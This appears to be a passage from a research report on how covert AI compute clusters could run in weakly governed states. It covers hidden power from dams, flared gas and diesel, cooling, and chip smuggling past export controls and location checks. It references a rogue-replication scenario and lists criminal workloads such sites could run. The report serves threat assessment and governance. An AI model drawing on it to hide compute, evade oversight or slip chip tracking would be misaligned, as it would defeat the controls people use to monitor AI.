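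Small dams suit a hidden site better. In 2020 Virunga National Park, in a part of eastern Congo where dozens of armed groups operate, began mining Bitcoin in shipping containers next to a new hydroelectric plant. The plant was finished before it had enough local customers, and the miners bought power that would otherwise have been wasted. Armed park rangers guarded the area. An AI operator would want almost exactly this arrangement, at a scale between the room-size and mid-size clusters.

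Dams depend on rain, a weakness that money can't fix quickly. In 2024 a drought lowered the lake behind the Kariba dam so far that many Zambians had electricity for only a few hours a day. A small plant on a mountain river has little or no reservoir, so its output can fall every dry season. The operator has to size the cluster for the power available in the driest month or have another source of power.

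### Mining without permission

Licensed miners in Ethiopia had contracts, meters and customs papers, so Iran is a better guide to what people can do without them. Iran legalized mining in 2019 and suspended it in 2021 because of blackouts. Officials said at the time that licensed miners used about 300 MW and illegal ones perhaps 1 to 2 GW. The illegal machines ran in homes, workshops and farm buildings, on electricity that the government subsidizes heavily.

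If those estimates are roughly right, Iranians hid as much electricity use as a frontier cluster's from a government that polices its citizens closely, but they spread it across thousands of separate places. A home connection can power a few mining machines, or one AI server at most. Iran's experience is much better evidence for the scenario in the METR study of rogue replication, in which copies of a model run in many rooms, than for a secret hall with 10,000 chips. Awol reports more raids and seasonal shutdowns in Iran throughout 2025.

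Libya also has subsidized electricity, and less policing. The central bank declared cryptocurrencies illegal in 2018, yet mining spread into factories and warehouses. In June 2023 the authorities detained about 50 Chinese nationals at a mining operation in Zliten, east of Tripoli. The site was big enough to need dozens of foreign staff, so somebody must have connected it to an industrial power supply and let it run for a while. Libya had two rival governments at the time, but one of them still shut the site down.

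By 2019 Medina ran seven mining sites in Venezuela with nearly 30 MW between them, somewhat more than a mid-size cluster needs. Four years later the government raided the sites, seized the transformers and detained his staff. "Everything was gone in one day," he told Awol. Shutting down a site takes much less state capacity than supplying it with power, so the Venezuelan government could do this even though it could not keep the power on in its second-largest city.

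Governments usually acted against cryptocurrency miners because the miners were using power that voters wanted. Kuwait banned mining in May 2025 after summer blackouts, and Kazakhstan cracked down after blackouts too. An operator who generates electricity on site gives neighbors and officials less reason to complain and is not subject to grid rationing.

### Gas burned at the well

Oil usually comes out of the ground with natural gas. Where there is no pipeline, processing plant or buyer for the gas, producers burn it in an open flame, which is called flaring. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) estimates that the world flared 167 billion cubic meters (bcm) in 2025, about as much gas as Africa uses in a year.

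A cubic meter of gas holds about 36 megajoules of energy, so one bcm holds 3.6 × 10^16 joules. Spread over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is about 1,140 MW of heat. A generator with 35% efficiency turns it into 400 MW of electricity:

power = 1 bcm × 36 MJ per cubic meter × 0.35 ÷ 1 year ≈ 400 MW

Down To Earth's *Nine countries responsible for 83% of global gas flaring in 2025* (2026) repeats a World Bank figure of about four billion kilowatt-hours of electricity per bcm of gas, which is 457 MW averaged over a year and implies 40% efficiency. The Bank's summary gives the same four billion kilowatt-hours for all 167 bcm flared, which must be an error because it is too low by a factor of 167.

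The Bank's country data show that much of this gas is in weakly governed places. Iraq flared 17.4 bcm in 2024, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq gas flaring drops 1.6% in 2024* (2025). For Nigeria in 2025, Anyaogu's *Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring, dimming global hopes* (2026) gives estimates of 6.6 bcm from the World Bank and 6.1 bcm from the national regulator. It also reports that Libya, Algeria and Nigeria together flared more than 25 bcm, which leaves over 18 bcm for Libya and Algeria. Deol's *World Bank: 3 Middle East, 2 North African nations among top 10 flaring countries in 2025* ranks Venezuela above Libya and Libya above Algeria, so Venezuela and Libya must each have flared more than 9 bcm.

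| Country | Gas flared in a year | Power at 35% efficiency | Equivalent in 20 MW clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 17.4 bcm | 7 GW | about 350 |
| Venezuela | over 9 bcm | over 3.7 GW | over 180 |
| Libya | over 9 bcm | over 3.7 GW | over 180 |
| Nigeria | 6.1–6.6 bcm | 2.4–2.6 GW | 120–130 |

Other estimates go higher. Mohammed (2026), in *Global Gas Flaring Surges*, says that Iraq's flared gas could generate 8 to 12 GW, which would require power plants that are 40–60% efficient. Reaching 12 GW would take some of the most efficient large plants in the world. The British company Capterio estimates that Venezuela flares, vents or leaks 13 bcm of gas a year, according to El Financiero's *Metano ‘invade’ Venezuela* (2026). Espinoza (2026), in *En Venezuela se producen 4.000 millones de pies cúbicos de gas*, reports that the country burns 1,600 million cubic feet. This makes sense only as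 a daily figure, which would come to 16.5 bcm a year.

Even the low figures are many times the 0.05 bcm or so that a mid-size cluster needs. But the gas is scattered. Satellites detect around 10,000 flares a year, according to the World Bank's *Global Gas Flaring Data*, so the average flare could support less than 7 MW, about a third of a mid-size cluster. Iraqi sites are bigger, averaging 34 MW each, based on Rudaw's report that 214 sites in Iraq and its Kurdistan Region flare a total of 18 bcm a year. The largest fields could support far more than that, and many small ones would support only a few servers.

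Operators have to treat flare gas before they can run a generator on it. Gas straight from an oil well carries water and heavier hydrocarbons, and in some fields hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous and corrodes engines. The operator first has to separate the liquids, then remove any sulfur compounds, compress and dry the gas, and keep its pressure steady. Gas engines typically produce one to four megawatts each, so a 20 MW site needs between 5 and 20 of them, plus a few spares so that mechanics can service an engine without shutting down servers.

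Compressors are a common point of failure. In Monagas, the center of gas production in eastern Venezuela, an oil executive said only 35 of 118 compression plants were working, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Falta de investimentos dificulta meta da Venezuela de se tornar "potência gasífera"* (2026). Engineers there have proposed generating up to 500 MW from the wasted gas, as Solórzano (2026) reports in *Monagas busca generar 500 megavatios con gas natural*. That would take about 1.25 bcm of gas a year. Several companies have proposed similar projects to the government, according to La República's *Ejecutivos petroleros preocupados sobre falta de pieza clave para expandirse en Venezuela* (2026).

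Francisco Monaldi, an energy economist at Rice University, told Barbar that much of Venezuela's oil industry has no generators of its own and draws on the failing grid. The companies are short of electricity even though they flare enough gas to generate gigawatts. If turning that gas into electricity were easy, they would probably have done it already for their own use.

Anyone who can pay for the chips can afford the equipment. The World Bank estimates that ending routine flaring worldwide would cost $70–100 billion. Spread over all the gas flared, that is at least $420–600 million per bcm, or $21–30 million for a 20 MW site, not counting the generators. The cost could be much higher in remote fields.

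Bitcoin miners have also used flared gas. The American company Crusoe began in 2018 by powering mining machines with gas that oil producers in the western United States would otherwise have burned. It later built the Stargate campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, the campus started on electricity generated from gas on the site and adds grid power as it grows. Crusoe's history shows that the skills carry over from mining to AI, but the company had American oil companies, courts and spare-parts dealers to work with.

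In Libya, the supply of associated gas depends on oil politics, because the gas stops when oil production does. When forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar blockaded the oil ports in January 2020, national oil production fell from over a million barrels a day to less than a tenth of that and stayed low until September. A compute operator at a Libyan oilfield would need the goodwill of both whoever holds the field and whoever holds the port, who may be enemies.

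The surplus could also disappear for better reasons. Kazakhstan cut its flaring by 87% after 2012 through fines and investment, and a former Iraqi prime minister promised to end flaring by 2028, according to Shafaq News. European buyers want Libya's gas. RUSI's *North Africa’s Flaring Problem is Europe’s Gas Opportunity* describes plans for compressors and two new pipelines, and lists data centers and cryptocurrency mines as possible customers. One of its two authors runs Capterio, which sells flare-reduction services. But Libya's flaring rose 15% in 2025 as oil production recovered, according to ITA's *Libya among top global gas-flaring nations, World Bank says* (2026).

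Weak government is one of the main reasons the gas is still burning. The World Bank says the technology is available and blames poor regulation, a lack of pipelines and too little capital. Flared gas is the only energy source in this comparison that tends to be more plentiful where the state is less capable.

### Diesel and solar

Diesel generators work anywhere trucks can reach. An efficient one burns about 0.26 liters per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 10 MW takes 62,000 liters a day, which fills roughly two tanker trucks.

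| Cluster | Total power | Diesel per day | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-size | 0.12–0.15 MW | 750–940 liters | Four or five drums |
| Mid-size | 12–23 MW | 75,000–144,000 liters | 3–5 trucks |
| Large | 155–300 MW | 1–1.9 million liters | 30–60 trucks |
| Frontier | 1.2–1.5 GW | 7.5–9.4 million liters | 250–310 trucks |

At a dollar a liter, diesel power costs 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, eight times Ethiopia's old tariff. No Bitcoin miner could pay that for long. Powering an H100 would cost 31–60 cents an hour, or 16–30% of the $2 an hour the chip would rent for. That is expensive but bearable, so an operator with a good enough reason could run a mid-size cluster entirely on diesel.

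The trucks are the weak point, because five have to arrive every day on roads where armed groups collect tolls. In late 2025 the jihadist group JNIM attacked tanker convoys on their way to Bamako, the capital of Mali, and the government closed schools and universities for two weeks to save fuel. A 20 MW site would have to store almost four million liters to keep a month's reserve, which would be a tempting target and a fire hazard. A room-size cluster needs less than 30,000 liters a month, which one truck could deliver.

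Data centers in rich countries rarely run on diesel for long. Epoch AI attributes this partly to American air-pollution rules, which a gigawatt-scale site could breach within hours of running its generators. Epoch AI also says xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits. An operator in a weakly governed state could skip the permits, which would save months or years.

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but the sun shines for only part of the day, so a constant load needs panels rated at several times its power and a large battery for the night. A project under construction in Abu Dhabi combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, at a cost of about $6 billion. At the same proportions, supplying 20 MW would require 104 MW of panels and 380 megawatt-hours of batteries, cost about $120 million, and take up one or two square kilometers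 of land.

Southern Libya and northern Somalia get as much sun as Abu Dhabi but lack its ports, contractors and security. Solar power would cost more there, a militia could ruin the panels with rifles, and dust would reduce their output unless somebody cleaned them. Solar looks more useful as a way to save fuel, since a smaller array without night storage could cover most of the daytime load of a 20 MW site and cut its diesel deliveries by about a third.

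By 2025, makers of the largest gas turbines were quoting delivery dates around 2030, and large transformers commonly took two years or more, partly because of demand from AI data centers. A mid-size site can avoid most of the wait by using diesel or gas engines and smaller transformers, including second-hand ones. A large site would need a hundred or more such engines, or would have to compete for large equipment with customers who pay more and raise fewer concerns for suppliers. Room-size clusters can run on generators that hotels and construction firms routinely buy.

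### Which AI work could run on a miner's power supply

Each machine in a Bitcoin mine works alone, and fans can cool it in an open-sided shed. When the power fails, the miner loses only the income for those hours, and so can accept the cheap, intermittent supply that other industries refuse. AI servers are more sensitive to heat and dirt, and they cost far more, so leaving them idle is a bigger loss. Some AI workloads also tolerate interruptions better than others.

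Inference works fairly well on intermittent power. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 running eleven minutes after launch, so an outage stops work for its own length plus roughly ten minutes. An agent's working memory is lost when the power fails, but if it has saved its notes to disk, it can reread them and continue. A site with electricity for 18 hours a day would do a little under three quarters of the work of one with constant power, so 10,000 chips there would do the work of about 7,400.

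Several kinds of work can tolerate unreliable power. Whenever it has electricity, a site could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, search software for flaws, write fraudulent messages for later use, or run many small experiments. Losing power every evening would be more disruptive to work that requires quick responses, such as negotiating a ransom or controlling a computer break-in.

Power cuts are harder to handle when training inside one cluster, because every chip has to stop and restart together. Operators usually save the state of the run at intervals to limit the loss. For a trillion-parameter model, 1,250 servers can write a save to their own disks in seconds. After an outage, the operator loses the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. One cut a day is tolerable, but ten short ones could waste several hours.

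Training also makes the load unsteady. Each time the chips pause to exchange data, a mid-size site's demand can drop by megawatts within a second. A national grid can absorb that, but a row of gas engines or a small dam may not keep its voltage steady unless the operator adds batteries or other equipment to smooth the load. Inference is easier on a small power plant because the copies of the model don't all pause at once.

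Even legal data centers are beginning to accept some interruptions. Epoch AI describes an arrangement in which a data center sharply cuts its demand for 1–5% of the time in return for power it couldn't otherwise get. That is at most 438 hours a year, while a grid that fails for six hours a day is off for 2,190 hours a year.

An operator who owns generators would normally run them through those hours. At rental prices, 10,000 idle H100s forgo $20,000 an hour in revenue, while the diesel to run them costs $3,000–6,000 an hour. If fuel ran short, the operator could shut down nearly everything and still keep one copy of a large model running on two servers. A battery with the combined capacity of two or three electric car batteries would power both servers through a six-hour outage.

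## Heat and water

A cluster with 10 MW of IT power gives off 10 MW of heat, about as much as 5,000 electric room heaters, and the site must move that heat outdoors as fast as the chips produce it. Many weakly governed countries are hot, but a hot climate is less of an obstacle than it used to be because the newest AI servers accept cooling water at 45 °C. Outside air is cooler than that on most days in nearly every country, so an operator can often do without refrigeration.

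### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled data center, fans push cool air through the servers to carry away their heat. This is enough for older AI servers but not for dense racks. A rack of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips needs up to 227 kW of cooling, according to *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design guide from the server maker Supermicro. That is more heat than a room-size cluster of H100s produces. If the air warmed by 15 °C, removing 227 kW would take 12.5 cubic meters of air a second, or a wind of about 37 km/h through the front of the cabinet. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat with a flow of 5.4 liters a second.

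Direct liquid cooling that uses metal plates on the chips usually leaves some of the heat for fans to remove. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that the parts under the plates produce 70–80% of a server's heat. Rubin racks, however, have no fans.

The heat then has to leave the building. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes the main equipment for this:

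- A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across pipes of hot water, which then returns to the racks.
- An evaporative tower sprays water into moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it.
- A chiller is a large refrigerator. It can make water colder than the outside air, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity. A dry cooler or tower still has to get rid of the building's heat, plus the heat from the compressor.

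As a rule of thumb, a dry cooler can bring water to within about 5 °C of the outside air. The smaller the difference between the water and the air, the more air the fans have to move. On a 40 °C afternoon, a 10 MW site that returns water to its racks at 45 °C needs nearly 900 cubic meters of air a second. When the outside air is 30 °C, it needs about half that. Hot sites therefore need more dry coolers, which take up space outdoors and are easy to see from above.

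### Removing 10 MW by evaporation

Evaporating a kilogram of warm water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules (MJ). If evaporation alone removes the heat:

water = 10 MJ per second ÷ 2.4 MJ per kilogram ≈ 4.2 kilograms per second ≈ 360 cubic meters per day

The tower also has to drain some water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) assumes this adds an eighth, for a total of about 400 cubic meters a day.

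Actual water use depends on the weather. Zhang and colleagues modeled liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities and found that evaporative towers would use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 90 to 630 cubic meters a day at 10 MW. The low figures come from cold places, where the air removes much of the heat without evaporation. In a hot desert the incoming air is hot, so the tower evaporates extra water to cool the air as well. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year for conventional towers, or 270 cubic meters a day at 10 MW.

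The 400 cubic meters of water a 10 MW cluster uses each day is a modest amount for a rich town. In 2021 Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which has about 16,000 people, used 29% of the town's water. Based on the figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, the whole town used about 12,700 cubic meters a day, so a 10 MW cluster would have added 3%. Poor towns use far less per person. Aid agencies' minimum standard in emergencies is 15 liters per person per day, and the cluster's water would meet that standard for 27,000 people.

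A 10 MW site would need 400 cubic meters of water a day. Trucks could deliver it in about 13 tanker loads, several times the number needed to bring diesel to the same site. A pipe or a well is more practical, since one or two good boreholes can provide the necessary flow of less than 5 liters a second. Taking that much water during a drought could anger the neighbors as quickly as taking their electricity.

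A site beside a river can avoid evaporation by pumping cool water through a heat exchanger and returning it slightly warmer. Removing 10 MW this way takes about 240 liters a second if the water warms by 10 °C. A 20 MW hydroelectric plant with a 100-meter drop passes roughly 100 times that flow through its turbines, so an operator who builds beside a small dam for its power also gets nearly free cooling.

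Dry coolers need water only to fill and occasionally flush their pipes. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center holds between half a million and 1.5 million liters. A 10 MW site would need a tenth of that, which is less than a cooling tower evaporates in half a day.

Saving water traditionally meant using more electricity, because dry coolers could rarely make the cooling water cold enough without a chiller. Warm-water cooling has weakened that trade-off. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, dry coolers used less electricity than evaporative towers in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature, partly because the towers' spray pumps run constantly.

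### Dry heat and damp heat

A dry cooler cannot cool below the dry-bulb temperature, which is the air temperature an ordinary thermometer measures. Evaporation can cool further, down to the wet-bulb temperature, which is measured by wrapping the thermometer's bulb in wet cloth and blowing air over it. The wet-bulb temperature is well below the dry-bulb temperature in dry air but close to it in humid air, which can take up little more water.

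The two afternoons below show the difference, assuming that a dry cooler gets within 5 °C of the dry-bulb temperature and a tower within 5 °C of the wet-bulb temperature.

| | Hot desert | Humid coast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-bulb temperature | 45 °C | 33 °C |
| Relative humidity | 10% | 75% |
| Wet-bulb temperature | 21 °C | 29 °C |
| Coolest water from a dry cooler | 50 °C | 38 °C |
| Coolest water from an evaporative tower | 26 °C | 34 °C |

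Whether that water is cool enough depends on the servers. NVIDIA says Rubin racks run at full performance on coolant that enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. On the humid coast, a dry cooler could cool them without a chiller or evaporation. In the desert, its water would be 5 °C too warm.

The model by Zhang and colleagues gives similar results for whole years. With 45 °C water, dry coolers alone are enough for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land. Covering every climate zone requires 49 °C water, and Abu Dhabi, the hardest of the 57 cities to cool, requires 50 °C. Evaporative towers could supply 33 °C water in every zone, and 34 °C in Abu Dhabi.

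Mogadishu and Kinshasa are humid, but their afternoons rarely get hotter than 35 °C, so a cluster of Rubin racks there could use dry coolers all year. The highlands of Ethiopia and eastern Congo are cooler still. Dry cooling is harder in Baghdad, where July afternoons average about 44 °C, and in the Libyan Sahara. These two places also have the least water to spare.

An operator in the desert could run chillers in the hottest hours, when solar panels also produce the most electricity. Or it could spray water only in those hours. On a day with eight such hours, a 10 MW site would use roughly 135 to 210 cubic meters of water, or four to seven tanker loads. Hotter coolant would avoid the need for either chillers or spraying. Zhang and colleagues mention a claim by the manufacturer Frore Systems that its cold plates can keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips running on 53 °C water.

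Warmer cooling water also increases power use, because chips leak more current as they heat up. Measurements on one liquid-cooled server imply an increase of about 0.28% per degree. Going from 20 °C to 45 °C would add 7%, or 0.7 MW at a 10 MW site.

Older servers tolerate less heat. Nvidia specifies intake air of no more than 30 °C for its eight-chip H100 server, and Mogadishu is often warmer than that. An operator could cool a room-size cluster of these servers with 20 to 30 ordinary wall-mounted air conditioners. An operator with 10,000 second-hand H100s would need industrial chillers for much of the year, even in places where newer racks would need none.

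### Evidence from hot places

Singapore is humid and rarely cooler than 24 °C even at night, yet it is a major data center hub. The *Tropical Data Centre (DC) Standard*, published by the country's digital regulator, IMDA, reports several trials in which operators let their halls get warmer to save electricity. Digital Realty did this in two halls of 4.5 MW each, together almost as large as a mid-size cluster, and cut total energy use by 2–3%. BDx cut its cooling energy by 7% in a program that it says raised the temperature from 23 °C to 25 °C. Ready Server, with 160 kW of capacity, found that running at 29 °C instead of 24 °C lowered its total costs by 8%.

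The companies reported these results themselves. Singapore's outdoor air is also warmer than BDx's 25 °C most of the time, and warmer than Ready Server's 29 °C on a typical afternoon, so neither company could do without refrigeration. The trials are good evidence that ordinary servers can work in a warm hall in the tropics, but not that an operator can cool them with outdoor air alone.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a test that supplied eight racks of servers with air at 20–37 °C and found that tropical outside air could cool them without slowing the computers. An H100 server produces far more heat than most servers did then, so the finding may not apply to H100 servers.

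Most of the evidence for newer equipment comes from simulations. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compares cooling systems for a data center in hot, humid Tampa, Florida. In the worst hour of the year, total power is 1.68 times IT power with air cooling and 1.48 times with warm-water cooling. Zhang and colleagues give a ratio of at most 1.19 for dry coolers, but that is a yearly average and assumes very efficient electrical equipment. An operator with no grid has to buy enough generators for the worst hour, so the Tampa figures are the safer guide. By those figures, a site with 10 MW of IT power needs nearly 15 MW of generating capacity with warm-water cooling and about 17 MW with air cooling.

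Large data centers operate in the Gulf despite its deserts, dust and salty, humid coasts. Amazon opened a group of data centers in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates in 2022, and in 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. These projects are evidence that large data centers can run in this climate, but their owners can afford any cooling they need, so they don't show how cheaply a militia's client could do the same.

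### Dust, salt and stopped pumps

Desert dust blocks air filters and settles between the fins of dry coolers, which remove less heat until somebody washes them. Salt air corrodes the fins and, if it gets indoors, the electronics. Cooling with outside air is the worst choice in both settings because it blows the dust and salt through the servers. Liquid cooling lets the operator seal the hall and leave only the rugged equipment outdoors.

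Liquid cooling requires its own maintenance. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore launches world's first liquid cooling standard for data centres* (2026) lists corrosion, microbes and slimy films in the coolant as particular problems in humid heat. Any of them can reduce cooling or damage equipment, and even a small leak can ruin expensive servers. Even in Singapore, the agency notes, the industry may lack people who know how to install and run these systems.

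A power cut is the most urgent danger because servers often have batteries while the cooling pumps do not, so the chips keep producing heat with nothing to carry it away. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says in its 2025 call for research, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, that air-cooled servers heat up over 5 to 10 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers slowed down to avoid overheating about 30 seconds after the flow stopped, even though they were older servers of up to 160 watts, less than a quarter of what one H100 uses.

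Modern chips overheat sooner when cooling fails. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, says that water temperatures in dense data centers rise within seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in less than one second. Vertiv sells backup power, but the claim is plausible because a cold plate holds very little water to absorb heat once the flow stops. The chip normally shuts itself off before it burns out, so the operator usually loses only the work in progress. Vertiv warns that nearby parts such as memory may lack this protection.

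Keeping the pumps running until generators start is cheap because they draw little power. Zhang and colleagues put the main coolant pumps in an advanced design at 50–100 watts for every 10 kW of servers, or at most 100 kW for a 10 MW site. Running them for five minutes takes about 8 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of an electric car's battery capacity. The heat also has to go somewhere until the fans and chillers restart, and ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, describes adding a small storage tank to the loop for this purpose. If the water can warm by 10 °C, a tank of about 72 cubic meters absorbs five minutes of heat from 10 MW of servers. An operator who can tolerate interruptions can simply let the servers lose power at the same moment as the pumps.

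### Climate and the four sizes

Evaporative cooling becomes impractical at a dry site long before the other methods do. The figures in the table are for cooling towers that remove all the heat and tankers that carry 30 cubic meters each.

| Size | Water per day | Tanker loads | Effect of a hot climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-size | 4 cubic meters | One a week | A small extra cost |
| Mid-size | 400–600 cubic meters | 13–20 a day | More equipment and power, or a good well |
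| Large | 5,300–8,100 cubic meters | 175–270 a day | Dry coolers, with chillers in deserts, unless there is a river or the sea |
| Frontier | about 40,000 cubic meters | 1,350 a day | The same, with hundreds of megawatts for cooling at peak |

Climate alone does not prevent a cluster of any size, since chillers work even in Abu Dhabi. For room-sized and mid-sized clusters, it only adds a cost that is small compared with the price of the chips.

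At the large and frontier sizes, heat can make a barely adequate electricity supply inadequate. Based on the Tampa figures, 1 GW of servers would need almost 1.5 GW in total on the hottest afternoon with warm-water cooling, and nearly 1.7 GW with air cooling. In Iraq, this peak would come in summer, when the grid is already badly short of power.

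## How AI chips could reach such a country, and what they cost

Chips are the most expensive part of a cluster, and a weakly governed state has to import them. American law blocks almost all direct sales to Somalia, Libya and Congo. But smugglers have allegedly moved enough restricted chips into China to fill several mid-size clusters, mostly through countries with good ports and working governments.

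### From the factory to the buyer

A typical Nvidia chip starts in a TSMC factory in Taiwan. TSMC or a packaging company joins it to its memory, and Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell. The finished server goes to a cloud company or a distributor that resells it. A freight forwarder ships it, and customs officers at each end see a declaration of what the crate contains.

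A sale is easiest to refuse near the start of this chain, where there are few companies. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A second, stricter rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories and packagers now need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status. A front company would therefore have trouble ordering AI chips of its own design.

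Further down the chain, each seller knows its own customer but may not know who that customer sells to. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice if it goes to a third country, but provide no way to do either. Legal sales leave purchase orders, packing lists and bank transfers that investigators can examine later. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may lack these records, in which case investigators could lose track of the chips.

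### Which destinations need a license

Since October 2023, the United States has required a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries. The strictest terms apply to countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including Somalia, Libya, Congo, Sudan, Yemen, Iraq, Venezuela and China. By default, the government denies licenses for direct sales to these countries, or to companies headquartered there, except for some weaker chips for China and Macau.

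The embargo list includes nine of the ten most fragile states in the Fund for Peace's 2024 ranking, all but Chad. It does much less to restrict chip sales to the functioning but lax states that Menkhaus's argument points to. Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Mali are not on it, and a buyer in those countries normally needs no license for Nvidia's best chips. Of the seven countries whose electricity supplies were compared earlier, only Nigeria and Ethiopia are outside the embargo, and Ethiopia is the one that supplied hundreds of megawatts to foreign computing companies.

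The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, seemed likely to close this gap. It would have required licenses for chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for favored countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

The replacement is narrower. It adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely places for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments monthly. Under new terms for the United Arab Emirates, only deals between preapproved companies are exempt. That could matter for Somalia and Libya, because Dubai is a major trading center for both.

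The same rule covers renting. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will provide a company from an embargoed country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Linked data centers count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between them.

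A mid-size cluster is 13 times larger than that limit. But 750 H100s could run 7,500 copies of a model by the earlier formula, or roughly 200 to 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 at the lower measured speeds. The rule targets Chinese companies that train models, and a group that only wants to run one could stay within the limit.

The rule depends on what the supplier knows, so it also specifies what a supplier should ask. If a data center won't say how it checks its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. This gives honest suppliers a strong reason to turn down customers who give vague answers. It puts less pressure on a distributor who expects to close before an inspector visits.

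### Chips from China

China is the only country outside the American supply chain that makes AI chips in quantity. If Huawei sold its chips freely, an embargoed country could buy a cluster without Nvidia's or Washington's agreement.

Huawei has so far had few AI chips to spare for export. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver nearly all of them inside China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within days. The project would have had fewer than a third as many chips as a mid-size H100 cluster, and each chip would have been slower than an H100.

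American officials also warned in 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced chips anywhere could violate US law. This would worry a bank in Kuala Lumpur more than a militia already under sanctions. The militia's main obstacles are that Chinese companies want the same chips and that Beijing would have to tolerate the sale. A Chinese-supplied cluster is therefore more likely in a country whose government China wants to help than in one with almost no government. If Chinese production outgrows domestic demand, China could quickly become an important source of chips.

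### Checking where a chip is

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to divert chips after a legal sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

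Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defense act. The bill had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 km from the computer that sent the signal. Real networks add delay, which makes the estimate less precise. The method can confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but it can't identify the warehouse.

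The bill may not require even this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version that a House committee passed in March as accepting any one of about four kinds of check, including periodic visits to the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that visits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad after that.

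Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that newer cloud companies outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Those chips probably provide around 1% of the world's AI computing power.

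Location checks would be most useful in a transit country such as Malaysia, where police can visit a warehouse as soon as chips stop reporting their location. Once the chips are in a district that no police force can enter, a missed report comes too late to stop the delivery, though it may still give investigators a lead. Chips that could limit their own use would be a stronger safeguard, but they are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

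### What prosecutors have found

The best evidence on diversion comes from criminal cases, nearly all of which concern China. Most are still allegations.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false paperwork that named buyers there. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment relies on bank records and emails, including one in which an associate told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China.

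The largest diversion case involves Super Micro, one of the companies that could have refused a sale. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder and two other men with diverting servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* values the servers at billions of dollars, and Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, gives a figure of at least $2.5 billion. The group also allegedly deceived an American inspector. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

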